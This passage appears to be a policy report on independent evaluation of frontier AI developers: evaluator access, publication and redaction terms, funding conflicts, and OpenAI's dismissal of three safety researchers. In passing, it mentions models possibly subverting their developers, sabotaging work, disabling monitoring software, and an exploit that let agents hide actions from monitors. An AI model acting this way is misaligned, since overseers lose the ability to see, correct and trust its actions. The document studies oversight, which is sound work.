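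Hurel and colleagues pair the risks with technical, procedural and contractual controls, and say whether the developer, the evaluator or both should be responsible for each. Many of the measures Charnock and colleagues suggest are routine in other industries. Companies can give visitors accounts that expire automatically, record which files they open, and have them read sensitive documents in a supervised room. An API can let evaluators run some tests on a model's internals without giving them a copy. A dedicated liaison and standard terms would reduce the demands on staff. Some newer tools are less practical. Secure enclaves, which let outsiders run computations on data they can't copy, still require all parties to be online at once.

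METR and Redwood Research worked under similar precautions when they tested OpenAI's monitoring system in the summer of 2026. OpenAI gave their two researchers access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. The researchers had escorts on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. Security concerns therefore don't rule out deep access, at least for a small team and a short visit.

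### The promise of employee-like access

On 12 September 2026, Altman pledged to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). The phrase has no agreed definition, but evaluators and researchers soon described what they thought it should involve.

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published nine days later, described employee-like access as covering a developer's internal systems, staff and documentation. It recommended continuous assessments that start with three areas: how the company monitors its agents, what security controls and permissions it applies to them, and whether its models are aligned. In October, according to Mother Jones, METR said that evaluators running experiments on unreleased models should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure, including the training code,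 as an employee studying similar questions.

An employee usually doesn't have to predict everything a project will require. Someone who finds a strange result can search the code, read what colleagues wrote about it and ask the person who ran the experiment. An evaluator who has to negotiate each of these steps will work more slowly and may never learn that an important record exists. GovAI argues that embedding can also improve security, because evaluators work inside the developer's systems instead of taking material away.

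A promise of full employee access would still be hard to keep. Few employees of a large company can see everything, and an AI developer has good reason to keep some secrets from most of its staff. METR's wording is more practical because it compares an evaluator with an employee who studies similar questions.

### What OpenAI agreed to in November 2026

When OpenAI announced its four agreements on 16 November, it offered assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", as quoted by ITPro. These could include model snapshots, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff, depending on what each assessment needed.

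The table draws on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the terms Transluce published, and the parts of OpenAI's announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, with some details from press reports.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Four claims about whether models subvert their developers and whether OpenAI would detect it | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Monitoring and debugging of training runs |
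| Duration | Four months | No figure | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | No figure |
| Access | Selected models and snapshots, relevant code and data, training results, monitoring records | Snapshots, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models with raw chain of thought, selected tests, transcripts, safety documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
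| Choice of staff | OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may talk to; Apollo can suggest names | No details | OpenAI approves Transluce's team after screening for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest | No details |
| Grounds for withholding information | Technical infeasibility, security, intellectual property | No list; access as agreed with OpenAI | No list; OpenAI decides on requests for more access | No details |

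Apollo's terms are the most detailed on what OpenAI can withhold. UA.News reports that OpenAI agreed not to withhold data merely because it might look bad. This protection is valuable, but Apollo might find it hard to tell when OpenAI has broken the agreement. A company can describe almost any internal record as sensitive for security or commercial reasons, and an evaluator who hasn't seen the record has little basis for disagreeing.

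Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, and it can run some of its own tools and tests on the models available to it. It can request more access during the pilot, and will report which requests OpenAI approved or declined and how those decisions affected its conclusions. The planned follow-up in 2027 would add more models and deeper access to the tests.

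Within its narrower scope, METR can set its own priorities for the selected run and change its searches and experiments as it learns more. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to a second, broader assessment of its monitoring, but the two organizations have not yet decided what it will cover. Mother Jones points out that Goodfire's terms are the vaguest of the four.

Compared with GovAI's recommendations, the agreements are strongest on alignment. Apollo's work involves OpenAI's monitoring, and METR's second assessment would focus on it. No announced task focuses on the security controls and permissions OpenAI applies to its agents. The pilots with stated lengths are temporary rather than continuous.

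### The dispute over whether this is enough

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx also objected that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

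The restriction on conversations could be serious, because an employee who thinks the company is hiding a problem may not want to raise it through a process the company supervises. Apollo's formal conversations with staff must also be on record, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). Records help prevent misunderstandings but can also make people more cautious.

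Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed similarly argued that the new structure would make it easy for the company to keep things hidden. They had been closely involved with the outside report on the Hugging Face break-in. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled that during the week he left, he watched outside assessors negotiate for small improvements in access. He had asked colleagues why the negotiations were happening at all, given Altman's public promise. The three had a dispute with OpenAI, which is a reason for some caution about their view of its motives, but Mowshowitz and Von Arx reached much the same conclusion from the published terms.

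OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and can request formal statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also said the programme supports its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz thought it might plausibly satisfy those commitments, but noted that the company did not mention Altman's stronger pledge.

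The critics are right that OpenAI has not delivered employee-like access. Transluce says its own access is not comparable, and OpenAI, in its answers, describes a first step towards deeper access. It is harder to say whether the access is adequate for each task. Transluce can probably learn a lot about the quality of selected tests without reading Slack. But Apollo has to assess whether models tried to subvert their developers during internal use, and it could miss a great deal if it saw only the records OpenAI chose.

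The disagreement became more public in early December, when Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI was treating the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training", EconoTimes reported. That part was reinforcement learning. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access and was trying to influence decisions while talks were still open. Chen said that the assessors have access to the company's largest reinforcement learning run, as well as transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo can ask for more.

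Neither side has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders can't yet tell where the limit lies. The two accounts are partly compatible, because OpenAI could give Apollo a lot of material about one training run and Apollo could still be unable to assess OpenAI's claim about internal use. According to Infobae, Nightingale's researchers expect Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

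### How the scope can settle a value judgement

Choosing a scope means deciding which dangers deserve an outsider's attention and how much uncertainty about the others is acceptable. These are value judgements, and a developer that sets the scope can make them before testing starts. In October, METR proposed a broad survey of misalignment to OpenAI, and it had also asked to analyse incidents inside the company. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive".

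If METR finds nothing alarming in the selected run, that would be good evidence about the run but much weaker evidence about other models that OpenAI's staff use. If OpenAI then kept using those models as before, it would be accepting a risk that METR had not examined. Readers might still conclude that METR had found OpenAI's models safe.

The amount of material an evaluator can examine raises a similar problem. Imagine that a model sabotages its work in one of every 10,000 transcripts, and that an evaluator reads a random selection and recognises every case. The chance of finding at least one case in n transcripts is

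1 − 0.9999^n.

If about 1 in 10,000 transcripts contains sabotage, evaluators who read a random sample of 1,000 have about a 10% chance of seeing any, while those who read 30,000 have about a 95% chance. A company that allows time for only 1,000 accepts, perhaps without noticing, a 90% chance that the evaluators will miss it. That could be reasonable if the sabotage amounts to cheating on a minor coding task, but it would be much harder to defend if the model were disabling the software that monitors it. The company and the evaluators may never discuss whether that risk is acceptable, because the time limit looks like a scheduling matter.

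If Apollo can't determine whether the models attempted subversion, OpenAI would have to make another value judgement. It could restrict the models' use until Apollo has seen more, or let it continue because nobody has found a problem. Letting it continue would put the burden of proof on Apollo, whose access OpenAI controls.

Evaluators can contest a narrow scope. If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access, Transluce can take the matter to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's Safety and Security Committee, or go directly to the committee with its concerns. The committee could press for wider access even if the staff who negotiated the pilot had refused it. But an evaluator has to know that a record exists before it can ask for it, which is partly why critics consider access to Slack and informal conversations with employees so important.

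## What outside evaluators are allowed to publish

Evaluators often learn things they can't publish. In most arrangements the developer sees a report before the public does and can ask for changes, for reasons ranging from correcting a date to protecting a trade secret. Readers usually can't check the evidence themselves, so they need to know how much say the developer had in the report.

### From draft to publication

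Before testing starts, the evaluator signs a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI published extracts from its contracts in November 2025. Under these contracts, evaluators could use their work in research publications if the use was not commercial, disclosed no confidential information without permission, and had OpenAI's prior written approval. The terms of the contract were confidential, as were the outputs of any model OpenAI had not released by the proposed publication date and anything the evaluator discovered by using such a model.

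Under that definition, a finding about an unreleased model is confidential. If an evaluator discovers that a model can disable the software that monitors it, the evaluator can ask for approval to publish once OpenAI releases the model, but the finding stays confidential if OpenAI keeps the model for its own staff, even though the danger inside the company may be just as great. The definition also covers snapshots, so it could still apply to tests of an early version after OpenAI has released a later one. In one extract, most of the restrictions end after two years, by which time few people would still be using the model.

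Once the evaluator has a draft, the developer reviews it. OpenAI says it checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and that METR's report on GPT-5 and Apollo Research's report on o1 came out after such a review. Factual corrections are often useful, because the company may know that a test ran on a faulty version of the model or that it has since replaced a safeguard. But accuracy can be hard to separate from interpretation. A developer and an evaluator can honestly disagree about whether a model schemed or merely followed a badly worded instruction. A developer that can only comment has to persuade the evaluator, but one whose approval is required can withhold it until the report adopts its interpretation.

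Some developers also edit the text. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR disclosed in its summary of its tests on Claude Opus 5.5 that Anthropic could review and edit the summary and that METR approved the final version. METR could therefore refuse a change, but readers can't tell which sentences Anthropic influenced.

The developer then asks for redactions, and the evaluator may not be free to disclose that the developer made them. When METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring system in the summer of 2026, they gave the company a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary. CNA reported that OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary and that the evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions, although they had been able to in some earlier work. The evaluators said they expected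 more transparency in future.

The table compares these terms with those of two of the pilots OpenAI announced in November and those of METR's spring study of four developers. Apollo's terms are the ones Mowshowitz quotes.

| Work | Control of the text | What the developer can keep out | What the evaluator can say about omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract extracts published by OpenAI (2025) | OpenAI must approve publication | Confidential information, including findings on unreleased models | No details |
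| METR, report on four developers | METR writes the public report | Non-public information that a company has not approved for disclosure | No details |
| METR and Redwood, test of OpenAI's monitoring | Evaluators publish a broad summary | Sensitive information, and the detail of the full report | Nothing about redactions without OpenAI's agreement |
| Transluce, pilot at OpenAI | Transluce has editorial control | Intellectual property, other non-public information, all results on internal-only models | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |
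| Apollo Research, pilot at OpenAI | Apollo publishes two reports | Confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions affect its conclusions |

The November terms are clearly better for readers than the summer terms. Transluce and Apollo can both warn the public when missing evidence matters, and Transluce could publish its terms before it started work. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is still a serious restriction, because the pilots are supposed to examine risks that arise inside the company before it releases a model.

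### When a secret is also evidence of risk

A right to redact lets the developer remove particular information, such as the code an attacker would need to repeat an exploit, while the evaluator can still report that the safeguard failed. If the developer also has a right to approve conclusions, it can stop the evaluator from reporting the failure at all. Developers have a good case for redacting secrets, but letting them approve conclusions would defeat much of the purpose of hiring an outsider.

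The two rights can have the same effect when the secret information is also the evidence of a risk. A person with knowledge of past dealings with the companies told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions. The speed of a company's research is a likely example. In November 2026 METR reported on how much Anthropic's use of AI was accelerating its development of new models. According to NPR, the report raised concerns about how close the leading companies are to having AI build more powerful AI on its own. The same information would help a rival estimate when Anthropic's next model will be ready. METR published its report, but a developer could sincerely call such figures a trade secret and ask an evaluator to remove them.

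An evaluator that cannot publish the main evidence for a conclusion can publish the conclusion without it, weaken the conclusion, or drop it. If the evaluator publishes, the developer can dismiss the claim as unsupported while holding the missing evidence. The developer would then have something close to a veto, even if the contract gives the evaluator full editorial control.

Apollo's terms partly address this problem by barring OpenAI from asking for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But OpenAI can still ask Apollo to remove the evidence in the hard cases, where a finding is both unfavourable and confidential. Apollo's ability to explain the effect of a redaction is probably more useful in practice than this restriction, because Apollo doesn't have to prove why OpenAI asked.

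Apollo also can't publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for two weeks, Apollo could look for logs that show the gap or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If there are no logs and OpenAI declines, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined and how that limits the conclusions, but not what the engineer said. This rule protects readers from office rumours, but it also lets OpenAI keep out true information that exists only in employees' memories.

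The board's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, will receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings even if the public doesn't. But outsiders who never see the full report will find it hard to judge whether the committee responded well. Transluce can also appeal against redactions in the same way as against limits on its access, though every body that hears such an appeal belongs to OpenAI or to the foundation that oversees it.

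### The negotiations of September and October 2026

The chief executives publicly promised evaluators more freedom than these terms give them. In September, Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence", but also that companies should be able to protect sensitive information.

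Reuters reported that as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were privately seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks. The companies feared that findings could reveal trade secrets. One of the two people said the ideas for preventing leaks included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have changed, according to one person.

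Anthropic replied that the description was not accurate for all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they publish. For new firms, Anthropic reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the reviewers learn how its models operate and build a working relationship.

OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

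The account of the private talks relies on anonymous sources, and only one of them described the change after 5 October. But neither company's reply flatly contradicts the account. Anthropic objected to the description of "all" its discussions, so some may have fit it, and its terms for new firms do include approval. OpenAI's denial concerns the full text, and its contract extracts from the previous year had required written approval before publication. Two weeks after the Reuters report, METR and Redwood published the summary whose redactions they could not independently disclose. They had agreed to those terms for an earlier exercise, so OpenAI may have changed its practice since then, but that practice had not been as standard as the company suggested.

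Anthropic's separate terms for new firms are reasonable in purpose, since a team that has never worked with a developer is more likely to misunderstand a system or accidentally reveal something sensitive. But a right to comment and to redact secrets would deal with most of that risk, and requiring approval gives Anthropic more control. It also gives a new firm a reason to be agreeable, because Anthropic decides when the working relationship is good enough for the firm to publish freely. When Anthropic named Faculty as its first embedded evaluator in September, it was still working out how Faculty would report its findings.

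The White House accord did nothing to settle these questions, because it doesn't explain how outside reviews should work.

### The evaluators' letter

Evaluators had set out their own terms while the talks were under way. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that also publishes the AEF-1 disclosure standard, released an open letter on 18 September. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls on every leading AI company to let embedded evaluators assess its models, its safety practices and any significant incidents of real-world harm. More than 100 people signed it at first, and by October it had over 200 signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. Its main demands, with evidence from recent cases, are:

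- Evaluators should be independent, have full editorial control, and disclose and reduce conflicts of interest, including commercial ties. OpenAI's 2025 contracts and the talks that Reuters described show that developers do ask for control over publication.
- Companies should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff. Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 shows the benefit, because the system card included both Apollo's advice against deploying an early snapshot and Anthropic's reasons for going ahead with a later one.
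- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and companies should help them to be. The summary of the monitoring test shows what happens otherwise, since readers can't tell how much OpenAI removed from it.
- Evaluators should have broad access. The METR researcher who defeated Anthropic's monitoring software did so from inside the company, and could hardly have done it by sending questions to a finished model.
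- Companies should not retaliate. Evidence of outright retaliation against evaluators is thin, but fear of losing access does affect what they write. METR and Redwood told Reuters that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted their Hugging Face report.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), also recommends that evaluators be as transparent as possible by default, disclosing enough for readers to judge an evaluation's quality and limits and, where feasible, for other evaluators to repeat it. Few of the arrangements described above would allow this much disclosure about work on a developer's internal models.

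People who want stricter independence have also criticised the letter. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the Forum's members have close ties to AI companies and to the charities that fund AI safety work. For example, the head of one member organisation, Guidelight, used to be OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. Such ties suggest that editorial control alone won't guarantee an independent report. But they don't make the letter's demands wrong, and most people who know enough to evaluate these systems have worked near the companies that build them.

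Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1 can't stop a developer from using the prospect of future access to influence a current evaluation. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back may soften a report without being asked. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, similarly told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". It is much harder to write a contract that obliges a developer to invite a critic back than one that forbids it to edit the critic's conclusions.

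### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints the company's explanation of 9 October. OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the breach of trust went beyond what they had described in public. It denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns.

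Balesni and Korbak linked their dismissals to their contact with evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the investigation. In posts quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had told him he was losing his job over how he communicated with METR, but had given no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his warnings that the industry was losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

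Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him in his exit call that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that he took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. In their letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, the researchers wrote that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to The Insider's *OpenAI уволила трех исследователей безопасности ИИ за «нарушение доверия»*. If so, the disagreement may partly be about what counts as sensitive, which evaluators and developers also argue about when they redact a report.

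The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. The Wall Street Journal's sources said OpenAI accused the three of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation, and the company said their misconduct went further than that. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that this could describe anything from a pretext for firing them to a breach that left OpenAI no choice. He notes that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, but that a company may have legal and practical reasons not to explain a dismissal. In late November he still described the offence only as some form of inappropriate sharing.

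One of the researchers' fears was that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to withdraw from its work with METR, but in November the company named METR as one of its four assessors.

The effect on the remaining staff may last longer. In a post quoted by CNBC, Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. Clear rules would help even if the company was justified in all three cases. Employees who don't know what they're allowed to share will tend to tell evaluators less, which will make the evaluators' reports less complete.

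### What readers lose when unfavourable reports stay private

Readers can be misled even if every published report is honest. Suppose 10% of new models have a serious fault, and three evaluators test each model independently. Each evaluator has a 70% chance of finding a fault if there is one, and none raises false alarms. The developer publishes one favourable report if it receives any, and keeps the other reports private.

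For a faulty model, the chance that all three evaluators find the fault is 0.7³, or about 34%. The developer will therefore have at least one favourable report to publish about 66% of the time. A sound model always gets one. The probability that a model with a published favourable report is faulty is

(0.1 × 0.657) / (0.1 × 0.657 + 0.9) ≈ 6.8%.

A reader who assumes that only one evaluator tested the model would calculate

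(0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9) ≈ 3.2%.

The real risk is more than twice what this reader believes. If the developer had to publish all three reports, at least one of them would reveal the fault in about 97% of faulty models, and three favourable reports would reduce the probability of a fault to about 0.3%. The exact figures assume that the evaluators make independent mistakes. If they all use similar methods, they will tend to miss the same faults, and the hidden reports will add less new information.

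None of the cases above shows a developer suppressing a whole report because it was unfavourable. The summary of OpenAI's monitoring test, for instance, disclosed an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. But a suppressed report would leave little public trace, so the absence of known cases is weak evidence that it doesn't happen.

Developers could remove much of this doubt by announcing each evaluation when it begins, naming the evaluator and the date its report is due. In the example, readers would then know that two reports were missing and could ask why. OpenAI's announcement in November partly does this. Apollo has promised two reports, and people will notice if only one appears. Zhipu AI declined to name its testers, so nobody could tell if a report from them was missing.

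## Who chooses and pays the evaluator

A developer normally chooses its own outside evaluators and often pays them. Both arrangements create a conflict of interest because they could bias an evaluator's judgement. An evaluator may also use the developer's models for free, hope for repeat work, depend on the developer for access, do other business with it, own shares in it, or employ its former staff.

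Such a tie can skew a report even if nobody falsifies anything. Evaluators have to decide when to stop testing, how to classify a doubtful result and how strongly to word a warning. Someone with a slight preference for good news could defend each of these decisions and still produce a misleading report.

### How each tie could bias a judgement

Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, which experts see as a threat to independence, according to Reuters reporting in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. A developer can influence a result through this choice alone. If two evaluators agree on the odds of danger but disagree about whether to clear a model, a company that wants to release it can hire the one who would clear it, and she will sincerely report that the risk is acceptable. The company may not notice that it chose her for her values, because she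 will seem more reasonable. Mother Jones reported that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of an assessor's team.

Fees are the most familiar conflict of interest. A contract that paid more for a favourable result would plainly corrupt the evaluation. A flat fee avoids this but doesn't protect the evaluator's future income. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues warn that evaluators who need continuous demand from AI companies have an incentive to produce favourable assessments. The evaluator's worry is "Is my business going to dry up?", as Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, put it to CNBC.

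A rough calculation shows how large this incentive can be. Suppose an evaluator charges $500,000 per test, and after each test the developer hires it again with probability r. The expected number of further tests is

r + r² + r³ + … = r / (1 − r).

If an evaluator earns $500,000 per test and has a 90% chance of being rehired after each one, it can expect nine more tests, worth $4.5 million. If one harsh report permanently lowers that chance to 80%, it can expect only four more, worth $2 million. The harsh report therefore costs the evaluator $2.5 million in expected fees, five times its fee for the test, even though the contract pays the same whatever the evaluator finds.

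Long relationships have benefits too. OpenAI argues that sustained relationships with testers help the whole field keep up with new risks, and an evaluator on its fifth assignment will probably understand a company's systems better than a newcomer. An evaluator also has a reputation to protect, and it could lose every other client if it cleared a model that later caused serious harm.

Unpaid evaluators also depend on the developer, because they need access. If a developer stops inviting a nonprofit, the nonprofit loses its main source of evidence, which may matter more to it than a fee.

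Free computing credits fall somewhere between access and payment. Evaluators need to send a model many requests, and they would run fewer tests if they had to pay full price for each one. Credits for this purpose are hard to object to, since the evaluator can spend them only on examining the developer's product. But an evaluator can also use free models to write its own software or analyse its own data. The developer is then subsidising the evaluator's ordinary running costs, and the evaluator would have to replace that subsidy if the developer withdrew it.

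Shareholdings can bias individuals or whole organisations. A tester who used to work for a developer may still own its shares, and would lose money if a bad report delayed an important product. The developer might also invest in the evaluator or try to buy it. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four embedded assessors, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined because it thought it could do more good on its own. That reflects well on its motives, but the price suggests that the owners of a successful evaluator could earn far more by selling to a developer than from years of testing.

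People also move between developers and evaluators. Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI for seven years before he founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes outside auditing of AI companies (Fortune, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, 2026). Such people know where a company keeps its records and which of its claims to doubt. They may also go easy on former colleagues, or be unfairly hard on an employer they left unhappily. The prospect of a future job at a developer could have a stronger effect, because the evaluator still has something to gain. OpenAI announced in November that its protocols for embedded assessors include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, which are usually waits before someone may take up work that would create a conflict.

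### Anthropic's agreement with Accenture

Anthropic's agreement with Accenture combines several of these ties. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Faculty, Accenture's AI business, would evaluate its models and that Anthropic would fund the work directly. Each company expects to invest $1 billion or more over five years. Anthropic describes this money as funding for building capacity, so the figure is not the price of a contract.

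The fee is probably not the most serious conflict. Even if Anthropic paid its whole minimum share to Accenture, the average of $200 million a year would be about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue. Losing that income would hurt Accenture much less than losing its largest client would hurt a small nonprofit, although it might matter a lot to the people who run Faculty.

Accenture has much more at stake in its other business with Anthropic. The two companies expanded their commercial partnership on 9 December 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). They formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, a practice with its own sales effort, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Anthropic's Claude models. Tens of thousands of Accenture's developers were to get Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in what Amodei called Anthropic's largest deployment so far. The companies also agreed to invest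 together in a centre for designing new products and to sell a joint service that helps companies adopt Claude Code and measure its benefits.

Accenture therefore earns money by persuading companies to use the models that Faculty is supposed to criticise. Some of the partnership's first products are for banks, hospitals and governments, which Anthropic chose partly because they have the strictest security and governance requirements. They are especially likely to ask whether Claude is safe, and if Faculty published a damaging report, Accenture's sales staff would have to explain it to them.

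The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter came out on the day Anthropic announced the evaluation agreement. The Straits Times reported three of the letter's minimum conditions for independence. Developers should not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant commercial business with it, and no payment should depend on its findings. Anthropic does not own Accenture, and nothing public suggests that Accenture's pay depends on what it finds. But it's hard to see how the partnership could meet the condition on other business. Stanciuc (2026) raised the same problem in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, noting that Accenture was already Claude Code's largest customer.

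Anthropic says it pays directly because the work is important and urgent, and no settled system for funding it exists. In the long term it wants the money to come from pooled or government sources. This is a fair argument for paying someone, because the independent nonprofits are too small to do all the work, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic should pay a business partner. For that, Anthropic cites Accenture's knowledge of how companies and governments use AI in practice, which could help evaluators notice dangers that a research group would miss. But Accenture gained much of that knowledge by selling and installing AI systems, which is also the business that gives it a conflict of interest.

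Anthropic has described some safeguards. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reported that the partnership is not exclusive, so Accenture can evaluate other developers and Anthropic can bring in other evaluators. Anthropic also plans to fund different evaluators in different ways until a better system exists, according to Asianet Newsable. A second evaluator with no commercial ties would be the most useful of these safeguards, because it could expose a finding that Faculty had missed or played down.

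Work for other developers would make Accenture less dependent on Anthropic, but it wouldn't remove the conflict of interest. Accenture had announced a similar commercial deal with OpenAI a week before the Anthropic one, as LexisNexis' *Accenture, Anthropic strike multi-year partnership to boost AI adoption* noted. If it evaluated both companies, it would be judging two suppliers whose products it sells. Accenture will presumably also want to earn back its own $1 billion, and there are only a few large developers to sell evaluations to.

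A stronger safeguard would be to separate Faculty's evaluators from the staff who sell Claude, giving the evaluators different managers and bonuses that don't depend on Claude's sales. The Tribune and Asianet Newsable mention no such separation in their reports on the agreement.

### Evaluators that refuse payment, charge fees or raise capital

METR gets its money from donations and a small contract with the European AI Office, and says it has not accepted funding from AI companies. It tells prospective donors in *Why donate?* that it can't take donations from employees of frontier developers or donations made at their direction. It also took no payment from OpenAI for its part in investigating the Hugging Face break-in. But it uses "significant free tokens" from developers for evaluations, research and engineering.

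AI companies have given METR computing credits since its early pilots. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes those pilots as informal arrangements in which companies also provided non-public access, and it calls for formal agreements. METR's refusal of payment still matters, because it can't use the credits to pay salaries. But METR describes the credits as significant on its funding page and doesn't give their value there. Readers could better judge its financial tie to each developer if it published the yearly value of that developer's credits and how much was used to test the developer's own models.

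AVERI has a similar policy. It refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts credits from six companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). When asked whether Google DeepMind had paid for AVERI's audit of it, Brundage said AVERI had taken no compensation.

In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research says it wants evaluation to develop into an industry like other well-established ones, and that it generally asks for a fair market rate until better mechanisms exist. A market rate has some advantages as a safeguard, because an evaluator that charges too little may have to rely on favours, while one that charges far too much has an unusually valuable client to lose.

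| Organisation | Support from developers | Other funding | Stated rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Free tokens, no money | Donations, a small European AI Office contract | Reduces conflicts where possible and discloses the rest in its reports; no donations from frontier developers' employees |
| AVERI | Credits from six companies, no cash | No details | No cash from frontier developers' executives |
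| Apollo Research | Fees, generally at market rates | No details | No pay that depends on results; no separate grants or investments from clients; staff with a financial interest step aside |
| Accenture (Faculty) | Direct funding from Anthropic | Accenture's own investment | Free to work for other developers |
| Epoch AI | OpenAI's support for one benchmark | Mainly Open Philanthropy, as of January 2025 | No lobbying or preferred AI policy |

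Apollo's rules are the most specific about money. The ban on separate grants is particularly useful, because a developer could otherwise pay an ordinary fee for a test and then reward the evaluator with a generous research grant. The rules don't address the risk of losing future contracts, and no rule that an evaluator sets for itself could do so.

The effect of private investment on an evaluator depends a great deal on who its customers are. Vals AI, for example, will have to grow to give its investors a return. If most of that growth came from developers, it would have a strong reason to please them. If it came from banks or law firms choosing which model to buy, Vals AI would have a commercial reason to be accurate, because a customer who bought a poor model on its advice would be unlikely to come back.

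Apollo announced in January 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a stated public purpose as well as profit. Its policy already rules out investment from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. But investors with large holdings in a developer could create much the same conflict, and the published policy does not mention them.

### What donor funding leaves in place

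Donations remove the most direct conflict of interest, because the developer doesn't provide the money and so can't cut it off. The evaluator still needs access from the developer, and donations can create other ties.

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* reports that METR employs former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some of its main funders are connected with effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good and has taken a strong interest in the dangers of AI. METR's ban on donations from developers' employees gives it some protection, but its donation page does not mention investors. A donor with a large stake in a developer could benefit from a favourable report just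 as an employee could.

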